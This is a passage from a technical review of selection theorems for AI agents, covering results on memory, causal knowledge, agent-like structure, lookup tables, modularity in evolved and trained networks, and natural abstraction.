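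- 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) if it came from the north
- 0.1b + 0.9(1 − b) if it came from the south.

These add up to 1 whatever b is, so the robot wins half of its bets on average. A robot that remembered where it came from would win 90% of them. The average regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44, and a robot without that memory cannot reduce it, even by randomising.

In general, the average regret is at least c(γ)/2 times the share of cases in which the memory merges two histories *and* the test requires confident, opposite bets on them. The figure of 0.44 assumes that this happens every time. If it happens in one case out of ten, the minimum is 0.044, so an agent could forget where it came from and still have an average regret of 0.05. It is therefore hard to prove from overall performance that an agent remembers something that rarely matters, even if the memory is vital when it does matter.

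Unlike the Gooder Regulator theorem, this one doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to keep its memory small, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows only that some memories are too coarse, so a robot that recorded everything it had ever seen would satisfy it. Nayebi derives several corollaries, including one about modularity and one about when different agents' memories must match. The latter also assumes that neither agent stores more than necessary.

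Another corollary applies to *regimes*, which are lasting conditions that change which bets are good. For example, rustling grass might be safe to investigate in one season and dangerous in another. If the best bets on the same test are opposite in two regimes, an agent with low regret must track which regime it is in. Nayebi compares such variables to moods or emotions, which affect behaviour across many tasks. The comparison is loose, since a single stored bit would satisfy the corollary, and Nayebi makes no claim about feelings.

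The mazes with only red doors illustrated a limit that all of these results share. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states "that are never tested by the goals".

### Interventions and counterfactuals

The transition probabilities in Theorem 1 describe what tends to follow when the agent takes an action. They also describe what the action *causes* if, as in an experimenter's intervention, no hidden cause affects both the choice of action and the result. Philosophers and statisticians distinguish this knowledge of effects from counterfactual knowledge, which is about what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

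Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't generally settle counterfactual questions. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a light, and tosses a fair coin inside each time someone presses a button. In one version, heads turns the light on for either button. In the other, heads turns it on for button B but off for button A, and tails does the reverse. Each button turns the light on half the time in both versions, so an agent would have no reason to act differently in one than in the other. But if someone presses A and the light comes on, pressing B instead would also have turned it on in the first version, but not in the second. Telling which is true requires knowing how the same coin toss would affect the light for each button, and pressing one button at a time never reveals this.

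The probabilities can also leave ordinary causal questions unanswered. If smoke and fire always appear in the same time step, Richens and colleagues' method can't show which causes the other, and an agent can pursue every goal in that environment without knowing. The agent would need to know if someone installed a fan that removed the smoke. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) shows that agents that keep performing well through a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

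## From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

The robot whose choices revealed how often a stiff door opens could have been reading its answers off a list. With ten pushes, the experimenter can ask only eleven questions, one for each value of r, so a robot with eleven stored answers would pass. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked the general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. LessWrong's index page *Agent-Structure Problem* collects the posts that followed.

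The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every sequence of observations an agent could receive. In principle, one could build such a table for any agent that doesn't randomise by running the agent on every sequence and recording what it does. The table would behave identically to the agent without modelling or searching for anything.

Garrabrant didn't think this settled the matter, because something has to fill in the table, and perhaps only an agent-like process could find good entries. A program could print every possible table, but picking out the good one would again take something like an agent. His longer conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful. A *Sphex* wasp does the same thing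 whenever it meets the same stimulus, and Garrabrant was willing to count evolution as the agent that did the searching. The conjecture would then hold for the wasp even though no search happens inside it.

### The size of a table

A table's size grows exponentially with the length of the histories it covers. With 10 possible observations at each step, the twelfth step alone needs 10^12 entries. At one bit per entry, a table for all twelve steps takes up about 139 gigabytes, while a table for nine steps takes up only 139 megabytes. A one-gigabyte limit on the agent's size therefore excludes the twelve-step table but not the nine-step one.

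The growth comes from having to remember the past. In the fully visible environments that Harwood and colleagues studied, the best action depends only on the current state, so a table for 20 states has 20 rows. That table would fit within any reasonable size limit, and Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form of an agent's world model.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that lookup tables are practical only in relatively simple environments, so rich ones require world-modelling. The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A limit on size forces an agent to compress its behaviour, but it could do that with a very compact set of crude rules instead of a world model.

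Sometimes compression does lead to a model. Richens and colleagues tested their agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For an environment of that size, a list of answers to the experimenter's questions about 100 trials of every transition would have about 200,000 entries. But the answer for each transition switches only once as r increases, so storing the 2,000 switching points is enough. Dividing each of these by 100 gives roughly the probability of that transition, so the shorter list is effectively a world model.

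### Whether the memory is a model

Shimi argued that existing selection theorems, including the Gooder Regulator theorem, reach only behavioural conclusions. On Shimi's reading, the theorem shows only that a regulator must be *able* to remember all the relevant data. Wentworth thought it also showed that the regulator contains an explicit internal model.

The mathematics supports a position between the two, though nearer to Shimi's. The theorem constrains something inside the regulator, since it determines which data the memory M must distinguish. But it assumes, rather than derives, that everything passes through a memory. If we also assume that the memory is as small as possible, behaviour alone determines its contents, because two sets of data share a memory state exactly when the regulator responds to them identically on every task. The mopping robot needed three memory states and had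 two possible jobs, so a table with six entries, one for each combination, would meet every condition of the theorem. The robot's memory would carry the same information as the probability of a wet floor, but the robot would never calculate with a probability.

The memory theorem that Nayebi proves likewise assumes that the agent's choices depend on the past only through its memory.

Other recent versions of the regulator theorem show that regulators have models by defining "model" broadly. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them much as a Bayesian would. It doesn't prove that the observer must interpret it this way, and the modelled environment need not be the real one. Under this definition, the lookup table also has a model, because the observer supplies it.

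Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs. This looks more promising, because two programs can behave identically and still differ inside. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, and a good regulator makes the world's output simpler than it would be otherwise. Let Δ be the number of bits by which K falls when the regulator is switched on. The regulator contains a model, in Ruffini's sense, if the two programs share information:

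M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0.

Ruffini proves that, given the output, the probability of any particular pair of programs is at most C·2^(M − Δ), where C is a constant, M is the number of bits the regulator shares with its world, and Δ is the number of bits it saves. If a regulator saves 100 bits but shares only 80, the bound is C times about one in a million. Ruffini concludes that regulators that share little information with their worlds become exponentially unlikely as Δ grows.

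But the bound applies to each pair separately, and there may be many pairs. Suppose a complicated world has an off switch, and the regulator just holds it down. The output becomes very simple, so Δ is large, but M is tiny because the regulator's program is too short to share much information with the world. Each such world is improbable, but there are so many that their combined probability need not be small. Even a large M measures only shared information, so it doesn't show that the regulator has a separate part that does the modelling.

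### Search and world model as separate parts

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, set out what a structural theorem would have to prove. The starting point was a statement by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof. With a correction that Wentworth added later, it reads roughly as follows:

*If a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process.*

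"Very likely" means that the probability approaches 1 as the system gets larger or steers more powerfully. The search process takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. It doesn't have to try every possible action. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, though Wentworth left open what the queries look like. Each must be a distinct part of the system that exchanges information with the rest only through these narrow channels. Stray physical effects, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, don't matter as long as they carry no information.

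Wentworth ruled out in advance any proof that a system merely *behaves* as if it had these parts, and any proof for environments with no hidden state. The second restriction excludes the original theorem of Richens and colleagues. He would accept a proof in any realistic mathematical framework but required a disproof to work in all of them, since a counterexample might depend on an environment far stranger than the real one.

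Commenters tested the premise with things that have large effects but no plans. Alex Flint suggested a virus that leaves a whole population coughing, and a computer programmed to break into other machines. Adam Jermyn replied that neither is robust, because people develop immunity and engineers patch the flaw. Thane Ruthenis gave an example of the steering the premise needs, a thermostat that could keep a room at the right temperature even if a hostile civilisation were trying to cool it. This requirement makes the theorem more plausible but restricts it to systems that can handle almost any opposition, which few real systems can do.

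Flint's main objection concerned the conclusion. Suppose an archer doesn't know whether the wind will carry an arrow 0, 1 or 2 metres to the right, and past shots support these possibilities with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. An archer with a separate world model would first work out the probabilities and then aim 1.1 metres to the left, which minimises the average squared miss. Flint's alternative begins with some plan, such as aiming straight ahead, and repeats three steps:

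1. Sample some possible models of the world, here amounts of drift.
2. Score each by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan a little to suit each model, by an amount that depends on its score.

With small enough adjustments, the aim also settles near 1.1 metres to the left. But this archer never stores a best guess about the wind or a set of probabilities for it. Flint claimed that modelling and planning can be entangled in the same way in any agent that does both by gradient descent, though this usually takes more computation. If so, every such agent with separate parts would have an entangled counterpart that eventually reaches the same plan, so good performance alone can't prove that the parts are separate.

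Wentworth claimed only that separate parts are very likely, so the objection doesn't refute him. Flint's procedure still has a recognisable step that compares models with evidence, though he suspected that he could entangle it further. The objection does mean that a proof must take efficiency into account. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of such an agent has to separate modelling from planning.

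He also gave an example in which efficiency has this effect. A computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collected the most resources, and makes more like them. It is hard to locate a world model in this system. To speed up the process, engineers train a network to predict how well a design will do, then search for designs that it predicts will do well. The system now has an obvious model and search process. But human engineers chose that arrangement, and Flint doubted that every natural process would arrive at it.

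### Altair's attempt to state a theorem

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair tried to turn the question into mathematics with a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. They use the word "policy" for anything that may or may not be an agent. The proposed theorem needs five ingredients:

- **A class of environments**, varied enough that simple tricks fail. If every environment were a maze without loops, a policy that always kept to the left-hand wall would reach the end without any map.
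- **A class of policies**, described in enough detail to show how each one works as well as what it does.
- **A measure of performance** across all the environments up to some time T, such as expected utility.
- **A limit L on description length**, to exclude lookup tables.
- **A degree of agent structure**, highest for an ideal agent and perhaps zero for a table.

One would discard all policies that are too long or perform too badly, and ask how agent-like the rest are. Altair hoped for a function f such that

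agent structure ≥ f(L, T, ε),

where ε is how far performance falls short of the ideal. Someone who knew the size of a trained network, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have.

L must be large enough to allow at least one ideal agent, or no policy will perform well. If T is too small, a table may still fit, as the one for nine steps did. The required score also can't keep rising, because only finitely many scores are possible by a given time and eventually no policy would reach it. This is why the formula uses the shortfall ε.

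The team didn't prove a theorem, and Altair wrote that they didn't yet have a conjecture either, because most of the objects in the formula were undefined. The inequality is trivially true if f is always zero. Altair also acknowledged that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and considered a proof of this just as exciting.

*Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, argues that such policies would be less dangerous than agents. Whether this is true depends on why they lack structure. A table copied from a dangerous agent would do the same harm as the agent in every situation it covers. It would be safer only in situations it doesn't cover, where the agent could work out something new.

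### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may not *use* the world model that its choices encode. A short LessWrong post in 2025 made the same point about the causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem: something inside the agent must correspond to that model, but it may play no part in producing the agent's choices. Similarly, someone searching a ship could find an accurate chart of the coast in a drawer, even though the navigator steers by memorised landmarks.

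An observer may be able to reconstruct more than one model of the environment from an agent's choices. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short of the required competence on a set of goals, one can construct a different model that fits the same behaviour.

The post suggested assuming more about the agent's form from the start. Most of these theorems treat the agent as a single box that turns inputs into outputs, so it has no internal parts for a proof to describe. The Gooder Regulator theorem gets further by dividing the box in two. One could instead represent the agent as a network of causes, with some points connected to the outside world, and try to prove that an agent with low regret must contain a simplified copy of the environment's causal network. The copy might be most accurate near the agent's inputs and outputs. Such a proof would be a structural result,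 but so far the idea is only a proposal.

One commenter suggested first proving what a system must do, then adding an assumption about its form and proving what structure follows. For programs, one could measure agent structure by the number of bits needed to turn an ideal agent into the given policy. Very few programs of a given length behave like an agent, so a program that does and is only slightly longer than the ideal agent is probably a modified version of it. The commenter admitted that this argument would need hundreds of pages of clarification. Mainly, it would have to rule out a different kind of program that is just as short and performs just as well.

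Researchers can also look for a model inside a particular system and compare it with the system's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigates a grid. The researchers use small classifiers to reconstruct a map of the grid from the network's internal activity, then check whether its moves make sense on that map. An agent that misses its goal may still be acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs, which behaviour alone wouldn't reveal. But agreement between the map and the moves doesn't prove that the network uses the map. A stronger test would be to alter the map inside the network and see whether the moves change to match.

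### Language models and shallow circuits

A language model cannot be a literal lookup table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^15 possible three-token prompts, a thousand times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter network. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) argues that language models nevertheless resemble tables whose entries are small computations. On this view, a network contains a vast number of circuits that share neurons, and it selects and combines the ones that suit the input. Each circuit is shallow, meaning that it takes few sequential steps. In GPT-3, a large matrix multiplication takes only about 14 such steps, because most of the arithmetic happens in parallel.

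The post offers this as an explanation for why the language models of early 2026 were so capable without being the relentless optimisers its author would have predicted in 2019. It cites the impression that models facing a hard problem try one strategy after another and rarely use the details of a failure to build a complicated new plan. Its author also guesses that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough enough safety training could check nearly all of them.

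Several replies accepted the description but not the conclusions. One pointed out that simple logic gates can be combined into any program, so a system built from shallow parts need not be shallow. Another asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers to be "aligned". David Mannheim replied that people also rely mostly on shallow rules of thumb and have poor short-term memories, yet still pursue goals.

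The post's author and commenters also disagreed about how much a model can carry forward from one token to the next. The author estimated around ten bits, the information in a single token, which would leave little room for an extended search. Commenters replied that later tokens can also draw on the network's internal states at earlier ones, which hold far more information, although each state can only feed into higher layers. The author concedes that long chains of written reasoning allow much more sequential computation, but doesn't work out how much this changes the argument. Leading models now do much of their work this way, so this exception may matter more than the general limit.

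*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the same comparison for a claim about behaviour: a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. The rarity of a task should therefore predict failure better for language models than for people. For instance, a small change to the rules of chess should worsen a model's play more than a person's. Testing this requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded. Even if the predictions held, that wouldn't show what is inside the network, because an agent with a world model learned from narrow experience could fail in the same way.

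One reply to the post about circuits suggested why training might produce them. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter to improve performance on particular examples, which favours specialised solutions. Natural selection acts on random changes through their effects over a whole lifetime, so a general ability to learn gives an advantage each time an animal uses it. If so, two processes that select for the same performance could produce different structures, which supports Shimi's advice to start from selection mechanisms. Another commenter objected that natural selection also mostly produces rather narrow intelligence, and that humans are an outlier.

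## Modularity: when selection produces separate parts

A system can have a separate world model and search process only if it divides into parts. Organisms clearly do. Wentworth's examples are proteins, whose subunits keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and flies, which grow legs in place of antennae when researchers alter certain genes. But when researchers evolve small neural networks on a computer, the networks usually end up with everything connected to everything else. A theorem about modularity would have to explain both outcomes.

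In 2021 Wentworth knew of simulations in which modules evolved, but of no general theorem about when this happens. He thought such a theorem could lead to others about agent-like structure. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague who publishes as Avery worked on this problem at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, with Wentworth as mentor.

### Measuring modularity

The usual measure of modularity is a quantity called Q, which treats a system as a set of nodes with connections between them. For a given division of the nodes into modules,

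Q = Σ [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ], summing over modules c.

Here m is the total number of connections, L_c is the number inside module c, and d_c is the sum of the connection counts of the module's nodes. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the module. The second is roughly the share expected there if the same nodes were connected at random. Researchers look for the division into modules with the highest Q and take that value as the network's modularity.

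Suppose six nodes form two triangles joined by a single connection. Three of the seven connections are inside each triangle, and the nodes of each triangle have 2, 2 and 3 connections. With the triangles as modules, Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Removing the connection between the triangles raises Q to 0.5, and putting all six nodes into one module gives 0.

Searching for the division into modules with the highest Q has problems even for simple networks. According to *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, this search overfits, so it can mistake chance patterns for modules. It also misses real modules, because it can't find more than √(2E) of them in a connected network with E connections. In one test, it found only 18 modules in a network built from 30 groups.

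The camp team also objected that a neural network isn't just a set of connections. Calculating Q requires converting the network's parameters into connection strengths, and no method of doing so seemed clearly right. Two strong connections may always cancel each other out, and a neuron with strong connections may never fire. Different methods can also lead to different conclusions about whether a network is modular at all. Daniel Filian, who had co-written earlier work that found modules in trained image classifiers, told the team that a different measure had shown no more modularity than chance.

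The team wanted to measure how much information the parts exchange. Mutual information, the number of bits that one part's activity reveals about another's, can be high even when the parts exchange nothing. For example, if one part of a network counts the ducks in a picture and another separately counts the shadows, the two counts will share information because ducks cast shadows. The team therefore proposed setting one part to typical values that no longer match the input and measuring how much the other part responds. They had tried this only on a toy problem with coin tosses and weren't sure which values to impose. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise calls the definition of modularity an open problem, so the team was trying to prove that selection favours a property that had no agreed definition.

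### Goals that change one part at a time

Researchers proposed two routes to a theorem. The first starts from environments that change but keep the same sub-problems. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in 2005 by evolving logic circuits and small neural networks. The neural networks took input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two high, on which certain patterns could appear on the left or right. One goal was to detect whether there was a pattern on both sides, and the other was to detect whether there was a pattern on at least one side.

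Networks that evolved under a single goal were tangled. Kashtan and Alon reported that networks that evolved under alternating goals had one module for each side of the input and a small final part that combined the two modules' answers. Only the final part had to change when the goal did. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, adds that evolution was faster under the alternating goals and that changing the goal at random produced no modules.

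The camp team suggests this might happen because modularity can make the search smaller when the goal changes. In a tangled network it is hard to change one thing without changing everything else, so a new goal may require new values for almost all the parameters. If a modular network has to change only one module, with a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) came closest to a theorem on this route with the exactly solvable model of evolution in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. In the model, goals that vary in parts lead quickly to modular solutions, while a constant goal leads slowly to non-modular ones. Modularity also declines once the goals stop varying, so predicting a system's structure requires knowing whether the pressure is still present, as well as knowing the system's past.

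Other simulations gave mixed results. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), simulated gene networks had to keep switching between targets, and modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings. It still didn't increase when only half of the relevant genes were involved in the switching.

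Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, proposed a simpler cause: an organism needs resources to build connections, maintain them and send signals along them. They evolved networks on a retina task with the fixed goal of reporting whether there was a pattern on both sides. In half of the 100 trials, selection also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections, but applied this criterion only a quarter of the time.

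| After 25,000 generations | Performance only | Performance and connection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

Clune and colleagues also mapped the best networks they could find at each level of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at every level of modularity, which helps explain why selecting for performance alone doesn't produce modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Networks that evolved with connection costs also adapted faster. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", they typically needed 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for networks that evolved without those costs.

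This is good evidence that connection costs can produce modules, but the modules need not match separate parts of the task. Connection costs also raised Q, though by less, when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Neural networks in ordinary software incur no penalty for connecting distant neurons, so the explanation applies to trained AI systems only if something else in training has the same effect.

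### The replication that failed

The camp team first tried to replicate Kashtan and Alon's experiment with neural networks. They left out the logic circuits, which were harder to implement, and used a simpler rule for choosing which networks would reproduce. Their networks were non-modular whether the goal was fixed or alternating. They then varied the mutation rate, population size and selection rule, and got the same result. They were planning a closer replication, but argued that an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested shouldn't depend on such details.

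Their explanation was that alternating between the same two goals thousands of times can select for a network specialised in that switch rather than a modular one. A modular network adapts fairly well to many changes of goal, including new ones, but a tangled network may need even fewer adjustments for one particular switch. In Clune and colleagues' test of adaptation, by contrast, the goal changed only once, so networks had no chance to evolve a specialisation in the change.

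The team acknowledged that their search might instead have been unable to find the modular networks. The 2013 study itself also contains evidence against their explanation. When Clune and colleagues changed the goals often enough, networks evolved without connection costs became about as modular as those evolved with them. Repeated switching therefore doesn't always reward fine-tuning. The failure may have come from the rate of switching or from some detail of the search.

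To test their explanation, the team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set of goals with the same sub-problems, so that any one goal would rarely recur. For example, a network could receive images of two handwritten digits, x and y, and have to output ax + by, where a and b keep changing. The network would not be given a and b and would have to infer them from its errors.

A reader tried a small version of this, choosing a and b from the nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 and redrawing them after every 10 passes through the data. To measure modularity, the reader replaced one digit and recorded how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to the size of that activity. If separate parts handled the two digits, much of the activity should stay the same. The average change was 0.68 for networks trained only on x + y and 0.55 for those trained on varying goals.

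The difference is in the predicted direction, but it comes from about four runs of each kind, and some networks with varying goals failed to learn anything. The reader was also rightly unhappy with the measure. A network whose neurons all had large constant activity would score as more modular, because any change would be small by comparison.

Varying goals also raise the question of what counts as a change in one part. The team defined a change of goal as modular if two networks exist, one good at each goal, that differ only in the parameters of a single module. A commenter pointed out that a large network often needs only a tenth of its parameters for a task. Two networks could then differ completely in that tenth and have the same idle parameters. If that tenth counted as a module, a change between almost any two goals would be modular. The team agreed that this was a problem and thought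 that the definition might have to exclude idle parameters first.

### Whether modular optima are broader

The second route relies on the idea that a search by small steps tends to end at broad optima. Wentworth argued that modular systems have broader optima. A module may have thousands of internal parameters but pass only a few signals to the rest of the system. Many changes to those parameters should then leave the signals, and therefore the system's performance, unchanged.

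Commenters objected that this is equally true of a network with no divisions. Its only interface is its output, and there may be many ways to change its insides without changing that output. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, and giving the right output imposes 10 constraints on them, which leaves 90 free directions. If requiring two halves of the network to exchange one particular signal adds 5 more constraints, we can be sure of only 85. There may be others in which the signal changes and the receiving half compensates, but Wentworth's argument doesn't include those. It identifies some of the freedom in a modular network but doesn't show that a network with no divisions has less.

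Charlie Steiner doubted that the argument fits biology. A small mutation can give an animal an extra body segment, and the animal may still be viable. Modularity seems to help in this case because it lets small genetic changes have large effects that aren't automatically bad, which is nearly the opposite of breadth.

Wentworth also offered a mathematical version. Near an optimum, the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the parameters, and its second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. For two parameters, its determinant is

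(∂²L/∂θ₁²)(∂²L/∂θ₂²) − (∂²L/∂θ₁∂θ₂)².

The last term measures how strongly the parameters interact, and the determinant is largest when they don't interact. A large determinant means a narrow optimum, because the loss rises steeply when its second derivatives are large. The area in which the loss stays within ε of its minimum is 2πε divided by the square root of the determinant. Wentworth took a large determinant to mean a broad optimum.

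In the loss θ₁² + θ₂² + cθ₁θ₂, both diagonal second derivatives are 2 and c is the interaction. If c is 0, the Hessian determinant is 4 and the region where the loss is at most ε has area 3.14ε. If c is 1.5, the determinant is 1.75 and the area is 4.75ε, about half as large again. The interaction widens the optimum because an increase in one parameter can partly offset a decrease in the other. Moving them by the same amount d in opposite directions raises the loss by only 0.5d², compared with 2d² without the interaction. Moving them in the same direction raises the loss more than before, but not enough to cancel the widening. For any number of parameters or whole modules, if the diagonal entries (or blocks) are fixed, the optimum is narrowest when nothing interacts, which is the opposite of Wentworth's conclusion.

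A reader who was about to join the camp spotted the problem. Wentworth conceded that the whole argument plausibly had a sign error and might be exactly wrong, and wondered whether the diagonal entries were the wrong thing to hold fixed. The reader suggested using the inverse of the Hessian, whose diagonal entries show how far each parameter can move if the others are free to compensate. If we hold those entries fixed, interactions do make the optimum narrower, as Wentworth had wanted. But selection doesn't obviously hold either set of numbers fixed, so the question remains open.

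In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (2022), the camp team then worked out what the Hessian of a neural network depends on. A *feature* here is the effect of a parameter on the output, as a function of the input. If the network computes θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), its features are 1, x and cos(x). For a network that fits its data perfectly, each entry of the Hessian is proportional to the product of two features, summed over the data. Fewer and smaller independent features therefore mean a broader optimum. In the extreme case of θ₁x + θ₂x, the two features are identical and only the sum of the parameters matters, so θ₁ can rise and θ₂ fall by the same amount, however large, without changing the loss.

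This favours networks that discard unnecessary information. The team saw a link to modularity, since a module passes on only a summary of what happens inside it, but they didn't prove it. A commenter objected that the example was too convenient because its output is linear in its parameters, while in most networks the effect of one parameter depends on the values of the others.

A more basic limitation of curvature is that the Hessian can be the same at optima of different breadth. A reply to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* points out that the losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at their minimum. Yet to keep the loss below one in a million, w must stay within about 0.03 of zero for w⁴ and 0.1 for w⁶. Singular learning theory measures this difference by how quickly the volume V(ε) of parameters with a loss below ε shrinks as ε does. If V(ε) is roughly proportional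 to ε^λ, a smaller λ means a broader optimum. For w², w⁴ and w⁶, λ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, rebuilt the argument for modularity on this basis. They call 2λ the *effective parameter count*, and compare two losses:

- **w₁², in a network with three parameters.** One can change w₂ and w₃ freely, separately or together, so the effective count is 1 out of 3.
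- **w₁²w₂², in a network with two parameters.** At the point where both are zero, one can change either parameter freely, but not both. The parameters with zero loss form a cross, and the effective count is 1, although there seem to be two free directions.

In the second case, using one freedom destroys the other. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this can't happen between modules that don't interact, so the freedoms inside each module add up. If one module sends signals to another, only changes that preserve those signals are guaranteed not to interfere, so modules that exchange fewer signals have more guaranteed freedom. They also used the argument to develop a measure for finding modules, a task for which Q had been unsatisfactory.

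This partly answers the objection about undivided networks by identifying a way a tangled network could lose freedom. But the comparison assumes that both networks have the same free directions, and a tangled network might start with more of them, or have ones that don't interfere. Bushnaq and colleagues present the argument as a heuristic that holds all else equal. They note that it would fail if modularity raised the effective parameter count for some other reason, or if real networks had no good modular solutions. The argument also leaves out freedom to change the connections between modules.

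The camp team had earlier reported that modular solutions seemed broader in small networks on the retina task, and asked others to check this in different settings. Even if modular solutions are generally broader, Bushnaq's later point about local search still applies, since breadth helps little if the search can't reach the broad region.

### Blocks of tasks

A corollary that Nayebi calls "informational modularity" takes neither route. It assumes that the tests an agent faces fall into separate blocks. For example, half of a robot's bets might be about whether a corridor leads to its charger, and the other half about whether the floor is wet. If a block makes up a share p of all tests and average regret overall is δ̄, average regret within the block can't be more than δ̄/p. Nayebi's theorem about memory then applies to each block separately. The share of cases in which the memory merges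 two histories that call for confident, opposite bets in that block is at most

2δ̄ / (p·c(γ)).

With an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.4, the limit is 4.5% for a block that makes up half of the tests and 45% for a block that makes up 5% of them. There is no limit for a block that makes up 2%.

For common tasks, the corollary shows that the memory must keep the distinctions each block needs, but not that it keeps them in different places. Suppose the robot stores everything in a single dial with four positions, one for each combination of the end it came from and whether the floor is wet. It can win as many bets of both kinds as a robot with two separate switches, and it satisfies the corollary just as well. Nayebi's discussion nevertheless lists modular decomposition among the consequences of task demands, which is more than the proof supports. Ruling out the dial would require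 a further assumption, such as a penalty that is lower for two switches or a search that finds them more easily.

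## Abstraction: whether different minds must use the same concepts

A robot that stores two facts in a four-position dial knows the same things as a robot that stores them in two switches. It is less clear that they have the same concepts, since only the second has a part that stands for "wet floor". Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that different minds living in the same world will mostly arrive at the same concepts. It combines three claims:

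- The world has short summaries. To predict a physical system's effects on distant things, one needs far fewer numbers than it would take to describe the whole system.
- Many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.
- The concepts that people use every day, such as "tree" or "temperature", are among them.

The first claim is mostly about physics, and the third requires comparing the summaries with human concepts. The second needs a selection theorem to show why evolution or training would favour minds that use particular summaries, since a mind could in principle summarise the world in countless ways. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of this work, describes such a theorem as something the selection theorems programme could hope to supply.

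They also make the second claim more precise. Minds need not all have the same concepts at any time. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but could learn it from a few examples. This makes the hypothesis more believable but harder to refute, because a defender can say that a mind without some concept hasn't needed it yet.

### What survives at a distance

The standard example is a gas in a box. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would list the position and velocity of each. The molecules collide constantly, and the collisions magnify any uncertainty about their paths, so the list soon becomes useless for prediction. But the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone who wants to predict what the gas will be like later needs these three numbers, which determine its temperature,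 density and pressure, and gains almost nothing from the list.

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) generalised this by comparing the world to the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is either "bat" or "cat", and each player mishears it 1% of the time. After 100 players, the last one has the right word only 57% of the time, so that word carries only about a hundredth of a bit of information about the original. But every player passes on a three-letter word, so the length of the message never changes.

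Call the original message M₀ and the nth one Mₙ. The information that Mₙ gives about M₀ can only fall as n grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing. Wentworth proves that a step loses nothing at all only if there are functions f and g such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and these functions carry all the information about M₀. In the game, both functions give the length of the word. In the box of gas, the messages are the states of all the molecules at successive times, and the functions give the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

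The equation only has to hold in the limit, which lets some noisy processes preserve information. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 mm per cut. If each piece were copied only once, the error would grow without bound, reaching about 10 mm after 100 cuts. With two copies of each piece, the *average* length of each generation stays within about 1 mm of the original, because the errors in a large generation mostly cancel out.

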